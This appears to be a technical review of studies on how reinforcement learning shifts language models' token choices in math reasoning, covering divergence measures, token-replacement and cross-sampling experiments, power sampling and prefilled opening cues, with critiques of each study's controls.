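Sampling from the base model could also provide a baseline. The test would sample a token from it at each position, keep the samples that differ from the greedy token, and count how many fall outside the base model's top five. If these samples fell outside more often than the RL model's preferred tokens did, even the shifted tokens would be unremarkable compared with ordinary sampling from the base model. A lower rate would be a reason to examine the shifted positions more closely.

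### Replacing every disagreement

Counting the disagreements doesn't show whether they produce the gain in accuracy. Akgül and colleagues tried to test this by replacing tokens. The base model generates an answer greedily, and its token is compared at each position with the RL model's greedy token. Wherever the two differ, the RL model's token replaces the base model's, and the base model continues from there. For all four pairs, these answers had the same pass@1 as the RL model's own. Akgül and colleagues therefore attribute the RL model's entire accuracy advantage to these few choices.

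The match was certain in advance. Suppose that the combined answer agrees with the RL model's own greedy answer up to position t, as it does at the start, when both are empty. The two models then read the same prefix, and there are two possibilities:

- If b_t = r_t, the base model writes b_t, which is also what the RL model would have written.
- If b_t ≠ r_t, the rule puts r_t into the text.

The next token is r_t in both cases, so the agreement extends to position t + 1. By the same argument, it extends to every later position, including the token that ends the answer. The combined answers are therefore identical to the RL model's answers and must have the same accuracy. Only a technical fault, such as a different prompt or length limit for one of the models, could have made the accuracy differ.

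This argument holds for any second model with the same vocabulary, whether or not it was trained with reinforcement learning. If the second model were trained to reply "0" to every problem, replacing the base model's tokens wherever the two disagree would produce "0" every time and exactly reproduce the second model's low accuracy. The match therefore can't count as separate evidence that the disagreements cause the gain. It follows from the fact that two greedy answers to the same prompt can only diverge at a position where the greedy tokens differ.

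The number of replacements is a real finding, since it could have been large. Akgül and colleagues write that the share of replaced tokens equals the rates in their table. This is puzzling, because those rates come from answers that the base model wrote, while the combined answers follow the RL model's path from the first replacement onwards. The two shares could be similar, but there is no reason for them to be equal. One run may have produced both figures, or the statement may be approximate.

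The test would be informative if the rule were changed slightly, to replace tokens only at reranked positions and leave the base model's token in place at shifted ones. The combined answers could then differ from the RL model's, so a match in accuracy would show that the choices from the top five are enough to reach it. Akgül and colleagues call the replaced positions "the reranked positions", but the 1.0–4.1% of tokens they report replacing includes the shifted ones. With the PPO model, leaving about one token per 1,000 unreplaced could make many answers continue differently.

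Full replacement also can't show how many of the replacements matter. A correct answer may contain twenty replaced tokens but depend on only one of them, while the others just change "the" to "we". To find out, researchers have to leave some disagreements unreplaced, for example by limiting the number of replacements. Akgül and colleagues also ran a version that picks positions by the base model's entropy. It misses some disagreements, so its result isn't guaranteed.

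The guarantee weakens once the models sample. In *Sparse but Critical*, one model supplies the token wherever the divergence between the two exceeds a threshold ε, and the other samples everywhere else. An appendix proves a limit on how far the combined answers can stray from those of the model that supplies the tokens. With KL divergence as the measure at each position, the limit is

KL(P_mix ‖ P_int) ≤ ε · E[N_0]

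P_mix is the distribution of whole combined answers, P_int is the distribution of whole answers from the model that supplies the tokens, and E[N_0] is the average number of positions without an intervention. As ε approaches zero, the combined answers become indistinguishable from that model's own, which is the sampling counterpart of the guarantee for greedy decoding. At practical thresholds, the bound is too loose to be very informative. With ε at 0.03 and 1,000 positions without an intervention, it allows a KL divergence of 30, enough for the two sets of answers to have almost nothing in common. The true divergence is usually much smaller, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Replacement experiments that use sampling can therefore fail, which makes their results more informative than those from greedy decoding.

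### What the random control adds

As a control, Akgül and colleagues also inserted a randomly chosen alternative from the base model's top 20, instead of the RL model's token, at the positions where the models disagreed. Accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse.

The control shows that disturbing the base model in this way at these positions isn't enough, and that it matters which token is inserted. Unlike the result of full replacement, this result wasn't guaranteed, because a greedy answer might have been stuck in a poor line of reasoning, so that any switch to another path helped.

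But a random token from the top 20 is a weak baseline. If each of the 19 alternatives was equally likely, about 79% of the random picks (15 of 19) would have a base rank between 6 and 20, compared with at most about 1% to 3% of the RL model's tokens. At about 20 insertions per 1,000 tokens, a typical answer would receive around 16 of these low-ranked tokens, many of them probably ungrammatical or mathematically wrong, so it isn't surprising that such answers fail. The result shows that the RL model's tokens are better than mostly bad alternatives, but not whether they are better than other sensible candidates.

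The base model's second choice would be a much stricter control. It matches the RL model's token at 61% to 86% of disagreements or more, and choosing it doesn't require knowing which token the RL model prefers. If inserting the second choice at every disagreement recovered most of the gain, the RL model's main contribution would be to identify where the base model's top choice should be replaced. The remaining disagreements, where the RL model chooses a lower-ranked token, would become more interesting if this recovered little of the gain.

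The control also doesn't test whether the positions themselves are special. That would require inserting random alternatives at an equal number of unchanged positions and checking whether they do less damage there. The RL model's own tokens wouldn't work for this test, because at an unchanged position its greedy token is the one the base model already writes.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues used two other controls at disagreement positions, while the base model sampled the rest of the text. The first inserted the base model's own greedy token, which separates the benefit of not sampling at these positions from the benefit of the RL model's choice. It helped less than the RL model's tokens did. The second, run on a small set of the hardest problems, inserted a random candidate from the base model. It produced no correct answers in 480 attempts, compared with 3 in 480 for the RL model's tokens. If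 the two kinds of token were equally good, all three correct answers would still come from the RL model's tokens about one time in eight.

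## What happens at the positions that change most

Comparing only greedy tokens misses any differences among the less likely tokens in each distribution. *Sparse but Critical*, by Haoming Meng and eight colleagues, compares the two models' distributions more fully. It uses answers that the RL model wrote, so it covers text that Akgül and colleagues' procedure does not.

Most of the results concern Qwen2.5-32B and two models trained from it with RL. One, called DAPO after its training method, scores 44.8% on AIME 2024. The other, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO and scores 25.5%, compared with 8.2% for the base model. The RL models sampled 32 answers to each problem, and the base model then processed the same answers and produced its own next-token distribution at every position.

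### Computing the divergence

If P and Q are the two models' distributions at a position, their Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

The invented position after "so x = 4." shows how this works. The last two columns will matter in a moment.

| Candidate | Base model (P) | RL model (Q) | Average (M) | Base model, top-p 0.7 | RL model, top-p 0.7 |
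|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therefore | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| So | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Now | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.085 | 0 | 0 |
| But | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The KL divergence from the average of the two distributions is 0.080 for the base model and 0.066 for the RL model, and the JS divergence is the mean of these, 0.073. The team usually calls a position high-divergence if its JS divergence exceeds 0.1, so this position wouldn't qualify, even though the greedy token has changed from "Therefore" to "Wait".

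But the team usually computed the divergence after removing the candidates excluded by the models' top-p sampling setting of 0.7. This leaves only "Therefore" and "So" for the base model, and only "Wait" and "Therefore" for the RL model. Rescaling the remaining probabilities gives a JS divergence of 0.38, about five times as high as for the full distributions.

Truncation can also hide a change. If one token rises from 0.75 to 0.99, it is the only candidate left in both models, so the divergence is zero. Without truncation, the divergence would be about 0.08 if a single other token held the rest of the probability. Truncation can exaggerate a negligible change too. A rise from 0.69 to 0.71 removes the second candidate from one model but not the other, which produces a divergence of 0.12.

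Truncation is useful because the result then describes the choices the models actually make under these settings. The team repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions, and with top-p sampling at 0.8 and 0.9. Most positions still had a divergence near zero, so truncation doesn't create the overall pattern, though it could still affect which positions exceed 0.1.

### Where the large changes fall

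On AIME 2024, the divergence is near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The DAPO figure is more surprising because DAPO trains without a KL penalty to keep the model close to where it started, and its accuracy rose by more than 36 points.

The pattern also appears in Mistral-Small-24B after SimpleRL training and in Qwen3-8B after DAPO training. The Qwen3 model trained for nearly twice as many steps as the team's smaller DAPO model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the sparsity doesn't just reflect a very short run. The 32B DAPO model also shows the pattern on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

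Average divergence is highest near the start of an answer, falls through the middle and rises slightly towards the end. The team links the early peak to decisions about how to approach the problem, and the late rise to formatting the answer and stopping. The replay effect from the chat studies could explain part of the early fall, because the base model has more and more of the RL model's text to continue. Individual answers vary a lot around this average, and large changes are scattered throughout them.

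The token alone is a weak guide to how much a position changes. Common high-divergence tokens include function words, reasoning terms and fragments of equations, while numerals and operators dominate the low-divergence positions. But "the" is among the most frequent high-divergence tokens even though nearly all its occurrences have low divergence. Whether a particular "the" has high divergence depends on which other tokens could have appeared in its place.

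The two RL models differ more clearly in the base model's entropy at the positions they change most. SimpleRL's large changes are mostly at positions where the base model was uncertain, while DAPO's also include positions where it was confident. Predicting changes from the base model's uncertainty could therefore miss some of DAPO's.

To see whether any fine-tuning would produce this pattern, the team also trained Qwen2.5-32B with SFT on 42,000 of DeepSeek-R1's answers. SFT produced more high-divergence positions than DAPO, and divergence was elevated throughout the answer. The SFT model's preferred tokens were also more often outside the base model's top three. Because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SFT examples, the objection about whose text the model learns from applies here too. The comparison shows that fine-tuning doesn't have to be sparse, but it doesn't establish that training with rewards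 is the reason DAPO's changes are.

*Sparse but Critical* makes a similar comparison of the parameters, dividing their total absolute change by the sum of their absolute values before and after training. For Qwen2.5-32B, the ratio is 0.00143 after RL and 0.00347 after SFT with the same amount of data and number of steps. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it is 0.00136 after RL and 0.00944 after SFT. The paper presents the lower ratios after RL as support for "sparse and targeted parameter adjustments", but the ratio doesn't show how the change is distributed, because a small change to every parameter and a large change to a few can give the same value.

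Over the 200 training steps of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, divergence from the base model kept growing, and it grew fastest at the positions that had already changed most. At successive checkpoints, the set of high-divergence positions came to resemble the final set slowly at first, then much faster near the end. The sets had to match at the last checkpoint, which is the final model, but the late jump suggests that many positions entered or left the set late in training.

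### Which tokens the RL model prefers there

At positions with a divergence above 0.1, more than 80% of DAPO's greedy tokens and more than 90% of SimpleRL's were in the base model's top three. These figures include the roughly 30% of positions where the greedy token stayed the same.

Without those positions, the figures are closer to the ones in the earlier studies. At least about 71% of DAPO's changed greedy tokens, and 86% of SimpleRL's, came from second or third place. Zhang and colleagues found 96% for GRPO and 74% for SFT. The new figures are lower partly because they cover only large changes. The earlier ones also include swaps between near-ties, which almost always involve the top few candidates.

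When k is at least 2, more than 80% of SimpleRL's top k tokens are also in the base model's top k. The overlap is slightly lower for DAPO. It rises sharply between k = 1 and k = 2, as it would if training often swapped the first two candidates, because a pure swap gives no overlap at k = 1 and complete overlap at k = 2.

A token can rank high and still be very unlikely, as the minus sign in the earlier example was, so it is useful to check probabilities too. The base model assigned a probability below 0.01 to about 5% of DAPO's greedy tokens at high-divergence positions, and to almost none of SimpleRL's.

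These percentages cover only high-divergence positions. Comparing them with the rates in the last section requires the share of all positions with divergence above 0.1, which the appendix shows only in a plot. The sparsity figures put an upper limit on that share. If fewer than 17% of DAPO's positions differ noticeably from the base model, fewer than 17% can exceed 0.1. For SimpleRL, the limit is 2%.

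The token-replacement experiments below give a rough estimate for DAPO. In one, the divergence exceeded 0.1 at 9.2% of positions, but the two models wrote that text together, which may inflate the figure. In similar experiments with SimpleRL, 3% to 8% of positions exceeded thresholds of 0.03 to 0.05, well above the 2% limit from SimpleRL's own answers.

| Greedy tokens at high-divergence positions, as a share of all positions | DAPO, estimate | DAPO, upper limit | SimpleRL, upper limit |
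|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the base model's top three | Up to 1.8% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Base probability below 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.9% | Almost none |

SimpleRL's limit of 0.2% agrees well with the other GRPO results. Zhang and colleagues found 0.2% with the same cut-off at rank 3, and Akgül and colleagues' averages allow at most 0.1% to 0.3% for their GRPO models. DAPO's rate could be several times higher. At the estimated rate, a 3,500-token answer from DAPO would contain about 16 positions where its most likely token had less than a 1% chance under the base model. The finding that RL almost never promotes unlikely tokens therefore holds much better for some training methods than for others. In a summary of *Sparse but Critical*, the team also notes that how far RL introduces novel tokens "varies across methods".

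### Clip-higher and the rare promotions

One likely reason for the difference is DAPO's higher limit on upward changes, known as clip-higher. For each sampled token, training maximises

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)·A )

Here A is the token's advantage, and r is its current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clip function holds r between the two limits. When A is positive, raising the token's probability no longer increases the expression once r passes 1 + ε_high. DAPO changes only ε_high in this expression, from 0.2 to 0.28.

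The limit mainly holds back unlikely tokens because it is relative. It has no effect on the first update after sampling, when r is 1. But the team makes 16 updates from each batch of answers, and r can move away from 1 during the later ones.

There may also be a feedback effect. If training mostly strengthens tokens that are already likely, the model's entropy falls and it samples unlikely tokens less often, which leaves fewer of them to reward. A higher upper limit slows this process. In the team's experiments, the model trained with the limit of 0.28 had higher entropy at its high-divergence positions.

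SimpleRL and DAPO differ in more than this limit, so the team also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice with DAPO, once with an upper limit of 0.2 and once with 0.28. The higher limit changed more positions, though the largest changes were smaller. It also substantially increased the share of high-divergence positions where the RL model's greedy token had been very unlikely under the base model. This is the best evidence that clip-higher itself lets training promote more of these unlikely tokens, but the team trained only one model at each setting, so the variation between runs is unknown.

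Ranks alone can exaggerate how much RL changed a model. With the lower limit, some of the RL model's third-ranked tokens had very low ranks in the base model. But this RL model puts most of its probability on its first one or two candidates, so it would rarely generate a third-ranked token.

The team cautions that these promotions, though rare, "may still be consequential" and notes that the stronger models make more of them. That correlation is weak evidence because stronger training changes many things at once. A better argument is that most tokens in a solution have little effect on whether it succeeds, so 16 unusual choices could matter more than 3,000 routine ones.

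Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, tested how much unlikely tokens matter during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO but used top-p sampling to exclude the least likely tokens from the answers the model generated for training. Even a mild filter, with p at 0.95, lowered accuracy substantially, and stronger filters lowered it further. The filter also prevented the model from trying bad unlikely tokens and learning to avoid them, so we can't attribute the whole loss to the model missing chances to make good unlikely tokens more likely.

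They also tried the opposite, giving unlikely tokens up to 20% more weight in training. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 42.1% to 43.8%, and pass@16 from 57.9% to 62.3%. A competing method that gives more weight to likely tokens reached almost the same average accuracy, 43.1%, but a pass@16 of 53.6%. It used a stricter upper limit of 0.24, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the results suggest that unlikely tokens matter more for the range of problems a model can solve in several attempts than for its average accuracy.

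Neither experiment tests the promoted tokens in a finished model. Researchers could do so by supplying the RL model's tokens only where the base model gave those tokens a probability of at least 0.01, and measuring how much of the gain is lost.

### Mixing the two models' choices

The divergence figures show where the models differ, but not whether those differences cause the gain in accuracy. *Sparse but Critical* tests this with cross-sampling, the form of token replacement mentioned in the last section. One model writes by default, and the other supplies the token wherever the JS divergence between them exceeds a threshold.

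In forward cross-sampling, the base model generates the text, except at high-divergence positions, where the RL model supplies the tokens. If those tokens are enough to produce the gain, accuracy should rise towards the RL model's. Reverse cross-sampling swaps the two models' roles, and accuracy should fall.

The two models often pick the same token even where their distributions differ, so the team counts only "effective" replacements, those that change the token. The table gives the average number of effective replacements per answer needed to roughly match the other model's accuracy.

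| Test, RL model and direction | Threshold | All replacements | Effective replacements | Effective share of tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL, forward | 0.03 | 75 | 38 | 3.86% | 8.2% → over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL, reverse | 0.05 | 51 | 29 | 5% | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO, forward | 0.08 | 410 | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% → over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO, reverse | 0.06 | 258 | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
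| AIME 2025, SimpleRL, forward | 0.05 | 26 | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% → over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL, reverse | 0.05 | 53 | 31 | 4.73% | 12.7% → under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO, forward | 0.1 | 326 | 230 | 6.47% | 5% → over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO, reverse | 0.08 | 261 | 181 | 9.89% | 32% → under 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, changing 38 tokens per answer is enough to triple the base model's accuracy. DAPO needs 280, about seven times as many, but much of that difference comes from its longer answers. As a share of the text, the difference is only about twofold. The thresholds also differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

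Small differences at the remaining positions could have added up and spoiled the answers, but they evidently didn't.

On AIME 2025, the mixture with SimpleRL scored over 14%, compared with 12.7% for SimpleRL alone. The team suggests that the mixture may avoid some of the RL model's mistakes. The difference could also be chance, because each accuracy figure comes from 960 answers to 30 problems, and random variation of about a point is expected.

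As a control, the team had the DAPO model supply tokens at random positions, and accuracy improved much more slowly. The improvement therefore depends on where the RL model supplies tokens, not just on how many it supplies. This is a fairly weak control, though, because the two models have nearly the same next-token distribution at most random positions.

The reverse results are harder to interpret. The base model's inserted tokens are mostly plausible, and many look interchangeable with the RL model's to a human reader, yet the answers still fail. The team concludes that small differences in wording can change the course of a solution. But on AIME 2025, accuracy fell slightly below the base model's. Losing the benefit of training should return accuracy to about the base model's level, so the mixing itself may do some harm by forcing the RL model to continue from text it wouldn't have written.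 Inserting tokens from an unrelated model of similar ability at the same positions would help measure that harm.

The experiment also worked with Mistral-Small-24B, but with a forward threshold of 0.002, one-fifteenth of the lowest used with Qwen. A position at that threshold has barely changed, so the claim that a few large changes account for the gain is better supported for the Qwen models than for Mistral.

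### What an intervention budget adds

The team also limits the number of replacements. With an intervention budget of k, the second model can supply tokens only at the first k positions above the threshold. After that, the default model finishes the answer alone. The team plots accuracy against the number of replacements.

Replacing tokens under a budget is more informative than replacing every differing token. As the last section showed, full replacement with greedy decoding must reproduce the RL model's answers exactly. With a budget, the base model has to complete the solution itself, including the later positions where the RL model would have chosen differently, and it may fail.

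Accuracy rises steadily from the first few replacements, with no sharp jump, and falls almost as steadily in the reverse direction. The benefit therefore seems to be spread over many choices, and the base model can use some of them without the rest. Accuracy would have jumped at the start and then leveled off if the gain depended on one early choice, such as the opening phrase, and would have stayed flat until the end if every replacement had to be in place.

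However, a budget always covers the earliest high-divergence positions, so the curve mixes the effect of more replacements with the effect of reaching later parts of the answer. Skipping the first 20 of these positions and replacing the next 20 would separate the two effects. The end of the curve is also less informative than the beginning, because a large enough budget covers every position above the threshold.

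If high-divergence positions drive the gain, giving them more weight during training might help. *Sparse but Critical* tested this with DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by adjusting the advantage for tokens whose probabilities were changing most. Increasing the advantage by up to 15% raised average accuracy on three tests from 42.5% to 45.1%, while reducing it by up to 15% raised accuracy to 44.9%. The paper treats the first result as support for the importance of these tokens, but the experiment provides little evidence about which positions matter because the opposite change worked about as well.

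### Choosing replacements by the direction of change

Divergence measures how much a distribution has changed, but not whether training made a particular token more or less likely. Huang, Meng and colleagues use a measure that does, the signed change in a token's log-probability:

Δlog p(y) = log p_R(y | x_<t) − log p_B(y | x_<t)

The value is positive if training raised the probability of token y and negative if training lowered it. After "so x = 4.", it is +1.20 for "Wait", −0.36 for "Now", −0.51 for both "So" and "But", and −0.59 for "Therefore".

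Under their replacement rule, if the token just sampled by the base model has a Δlog p below a threshold, the RL model samples a replacement. With a threshold of −0.4, the rule would replace "Therefore", "So" or "But" in the example but keep "Wait" or "Now". A rule based on divergence or entropy treats all candidate tokens at a position alike, so it would replace "Wait" even though the RL model prefers that token.

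They tested the rule on AIME 2024 with three pairs of models. The 14B model is the one Huan and colleagues trained with GRPO.

| RL model | Tokens replaced | Accuracy with replacement | RL model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32B (PPO) | 10.8% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| DAPO, 32B | 8.8% | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| UniReason, 14B (GRPO) | 5.4% | 53.7% | 54.6% |

Rules based on KL divergence needed clearly more replacements to reach the RL model's accuracy, and rules based on entropy needed more still. The percentages aren't directly comparable with those from cross-sampling, because these answers could be up to 20,000 tokens long instead of 8,000.

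Some of this advantage may come from how the replacements are counted. A rule based only on the position replaces many tokens that didn't need replacing, and these count towards its total. In the cross-sampling experiments, a third to a half of all replacements left the text unchanged. Counting only the replacements that change the text would show whether Δlog p finds more important positions or mainly avoids redundant replacements.

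The exact percentages are also uncertain. For Open-Reasoner-Zero, replacing 10.1% of tokens gave 43.3%, 10.8% gave 46.2% and 12.7% gave 42.8%. Differences of a few points between neighbouring settings are probably noise, so the perfect match in the table is partly luck.

Huang, Meng and colleagues also exaggerated the change that training had made. At the selected positions, they multiplied each token's probability under the RL model by exp(γ·Δlog p) and rescaled the results. With γ at 0.1, "Wait" would rise from 0.50 to 0.54. Accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher than the RL models', with no further training. They chose the best settings using the same test, so the true gain may be smaller.

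Replacing a few of the base model's tokens with the RL model's doesn't help on every problem. On some problems, accuracy stayed at zero however many tokens the RL model supplied. On a few others, a small number of replacements lowered the base model's accuracy, which recovered only with more. After reading some of these answers, Huang, Meng and colleagues suggest that the RL model had introduced tokens unfamiliar to the base model, which then couldn't continue coherently by itself.

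## Using the RL model's token only where the two models disagree

Cross-sampling depends on a divergence threshold, and the useful setting varied widely between models. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues use a rule called RL-REPLACE, which needs no threshold. It uses the RL model's token wherever the two models' greedy tokens differ and samples the rest from the base model. They also test whether simpler changes to the base model could produce the same gain.

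### How RL-REPLACE works

Both models read the same prefix. At each step:

1. Each model computes its next-token distribution.
2. A program compares the base model's greedy token, b_t, with the RL model's, r_t.
3. If they differ, the program writes r_t. If they are the same, it samples a token from the base model at a temperature of 0.6, with top-p at 0.95.
4. The token joins the shared prefix. The answer ends at the end-of-text token or after 8,192 tokens.

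After "so x = 4." in the earlier example, the program always writes "Wait". After "Let", both models prefer "x", so the program samples the token from the base model. The base model gives "x" a probability of 0.55, which training raised to 0.95 in the RL model. If a single other token holds the rest of the base model's probability, the program still writes "x" only about 58% of the time at this temperature.

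Sampling makes the test informative because of positions like the one after "Let". With greedy decoding, both models write "x" there, and the exact match that Akgül and colleagues found was certain in advance. With sampling, RL-REPLACE gets none of the RL model's extra confidence at unchanged positions, so it would recover little of the gain if the gain came mostly from that confidence.

The procedure is close to running the RL model, even though the base model supplies about 96% of the tokens. A written token differs from the RL model's greedy token only if both models rank the same token first and the base model samples a different one. That is probably uncommon, because at most positions one token is much more likely than the rest.

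### How much of the gain it recovers

Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on a public set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, after removing any that also appeared in AIME 2022 or 2023. They tested the models on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, generating 16 answers per problem. Pass@1 was 10.00% for the base model, 18.44% for RL-REPLACE and 19.32% for the RL model.

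Those percentages correspond to 192, 354 and 371 correct answers out of 1,920. The recovery rate, the share of the RL model's gain that a method reproduces, is therefore (354 − 192) / (371 − 192), or 90.5%. The 95% interval runs from 77.0% to 108.6%, so RL-REPLACE may recover the whole gain or miss almost a quarter of it. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of problems but not from differences between training runs, since there was only one RL model for this base model.

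The RL model supplied 4.0% of the tokens, or about 250 per answer. These tokens nearly doubled the average answer length, from 3,248 tokens for the base model to 6,217, close to the RL model's 6,504. RL-REPLACE was more accurate than the base model on 47 of the 120 problems and less accurate on 4.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues repeated the test on MATH-500 with two more model pairs, trained with the same recipe. The table also includes power sampling, which uses only the base model.

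| Base model | Base | Power sampling | RL-REPLACE | RL model | Recovered by power sampling | Recovered by RL-REPLACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.10% | 73.45% | 85.25% | 84.37% | 17.7% | 106.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.98% | 78.53% | 87.74% | 89.26% | 19.2% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.15% | 49.65% | 57.50% | 59.27% | 26.7% | 86.5% |

The Llama result is useful because nearly all the other evidence comes from Qwen models. Recovery can exceed 100% because RL-REPLACE always uses the RL model's most probable token where the two models disagree, while the RL model samples its tokens and sometimes produces a worse one. For Qwen3-4B, recovery above 100% could also be due to chance, since the interval extends down to 95.2%.

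### Sharpening whole answers

These results would say less about RL if the base model could make the same choices without any training. Lowering the temperature can't reorder the candidates at a position, but sharpening the distribution over whole answers can. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing answers from the power distribution

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

where p(x) is the base model's probability for a whole answer x, the sum runs over all possible answers, and α is greater than 1. They found that α = 4 worked best.

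Suppose "Wait" leads to one possible answer, with probability 0.40, and "So" leads to three, with probability 0.20 each. "So" is the greedy token because its total probability is 0.60. With α at 4, "Wait" gets a weight of 0.40⁴ = 0.0256 and "So" gets 3 × 0.20⁴ = 0.0048, so the power distribution starts with "Wait" 84% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 1/4 instead gives the two tokens weights of 0.40⁴ and 0.60⁴, so "Wait" comes up only 16% of the time. A reranked token could therefore result from sharpening alone, without any reward.

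Nobody can compute the sum over all answers, so Karan and Du approximate the power distribution. The model writes a block of text, then repeatedly picks a random earlier position and rewrites everything after it. Each rewrite is kept or rejected using a formula that favours text with higher probability under the power distribution. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, this raised accuracy from 49.8% to 70.6%, close to the 74.0% of a model trained with GRPO.

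Much of that improvement came from using a low temperature, since sampling at 0.25 alone reached 62.8%. The baseline in Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiments already used a temperature of 0.6, which is probably part of the reason power sampling added only 2 to 4 points.

The method didn't consistently help on AIME. With Qwen3-4B it scored 9.58% on the 2024 problems, compared with 16.67% for greedy decoding, and 13.75% on the 2025 problems, compared with 13.33%. With Qwen3-8B it did worse than both greedy decoding and ordinary sampling in both years. The share of answers ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, which is a natural failure for a method that favours probable text.

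The failure could come from the approximation rather than from sharpening itself. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that with realistic amounts of computation, the existing samplers don't reach the power distribution and mostly search for high-probability text. A much simpler search, which runs 16 drafts and keeps the four most probable every 64 tokens, scored 70.0% with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, compared with 70.6% for one of the more elaborate samplers.

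Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution directly. The instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B reached 78.4% on MATH-500, compared with 75.4% using low-temperature sampling. The base model, when trained this way, collapsed into very short answers. Each extra token can only lower an answer's total probability, so a power distribution tends to favour short answers. RL, by contrast, doubled the length of Qwen3-4B's answers on AIME.

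Sharpening therefore probably doesn't explain most of the AIME gain. The evidence is incomplete, though, because Talwar and colleagues didn't test AIME, and their fine-tuning results cover only two models, both of which already followed instructions.

### The opening word

All 1,920 RL-REPLACE answers on AIME begin with the RL model's usual first word, "Alright". Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured the word's effect by making the base model start with it and then continue by itself.

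| Method | Pass@1 on AIME | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Forced to start with "Alright, I" | 11.61% | 17% |
| Forced to start with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's greedy token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| RL-REPLACE | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.32% | 100% |

Forcing a single word recovers about a third of the gain. This estimate is rough because forcing "Alright, I" recovers only half as much, and the base model's score varied by about 2 points between runs.

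The later replacements add another 5.2 points (interval 3.1 to 7.6). Using the base model's greedy token where the two models disagree adds 1.5 points, so part of the benefit comes from not sampling there. The other 3.7 points depend on the RL model's choices.

The experiment doesn't show what the later replacements would achieve without "Alright". They might work partly because the opening has put the base model into a particular style of reasoning. Replacing tokens at every disagreement except those in the opening would test this.

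### Short cues that match RL

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that an answer's opening had a much larger effect. They looked for cues, which are openings of one or two tokens that improve the rest of an answer. For each model and prompt, they sampled answers to 30 training problems with each of the 20 most probable openings, then chose the opening whose answers agreed most with one another. This search didn't use the correct answers.

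They then supplied the chosen cue and let the base model write the rest, a technique called prefilling. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the cue was a full stop, which completes the last sentence of the prompt, then a blank line and "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, it was "Alright" followed by a comma. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

| Model and test | Base model | Base model with cue | RL model | Share of the RL gain |
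|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 109% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 121% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 7.6% | 21.3% | 21.9% | 96% |

The choice of cue matters. Ten random openings gave Olmo between 27% and 47% on MATH-500, around its score with no cue.

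RL training made the same cues more likely. Over 300 steps of GRPO, the probability of Olmo's cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65 and Qwen3-14B's from 0.04 to 0.58. Before training, on average, the blank line was already Olmo's second most probable first token, and "Okay" was the most probable token to follow it. Training therefore reranked the candidates for the first token and left the greedy choice for the second unchanged.

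A cue can be effective even if the base model ranks it low. Without the blank line, "Okay" ranked 542nd on average directly after the prompt, yet Olmo scored 74.9% when "Okay" was prefilled.

Wang and colleagues also measured KL divergence at each position of the RL models' MATH-500 answers. The divergence peaked at the first two positions and stayed small afterwards. They found the same pattern in text written by the base models.

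This comparison is biased towards the opening because it averages over answers at each position. An opening that changes in every answer keeps its full divergence in the average. If later changes have a divergence of 1 but fall at a different 4% of positions in each answer, the average at every later position is 0.04. The result is therefore compatible with the finding in *Sparse but Critical* that important changes are scattered through the answers. In RL-REPLACE's AIME answers, the RL model supplied 6.0% of the tokens in the first tenth and 3.1% to 5.1% in each later tenth.

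Swapping openings between the models is a more direct test. Here the opening includes everything up to the first blank line, plus the two tokens after it.

| Who writes the opening | Who continues | Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL model | 43.7% |
| RL model | RL model | 75.1% |
| RL model | Base model | 77.7% |

Once the RL model has written the opening, the base model does at least as well as the RL model. Training's other changes don't seem to have helped Olmo on this test. The second row is harder to interpret because many of Olmo's uncued answers are a line or two long, so some probably finish before the RL model can take over.

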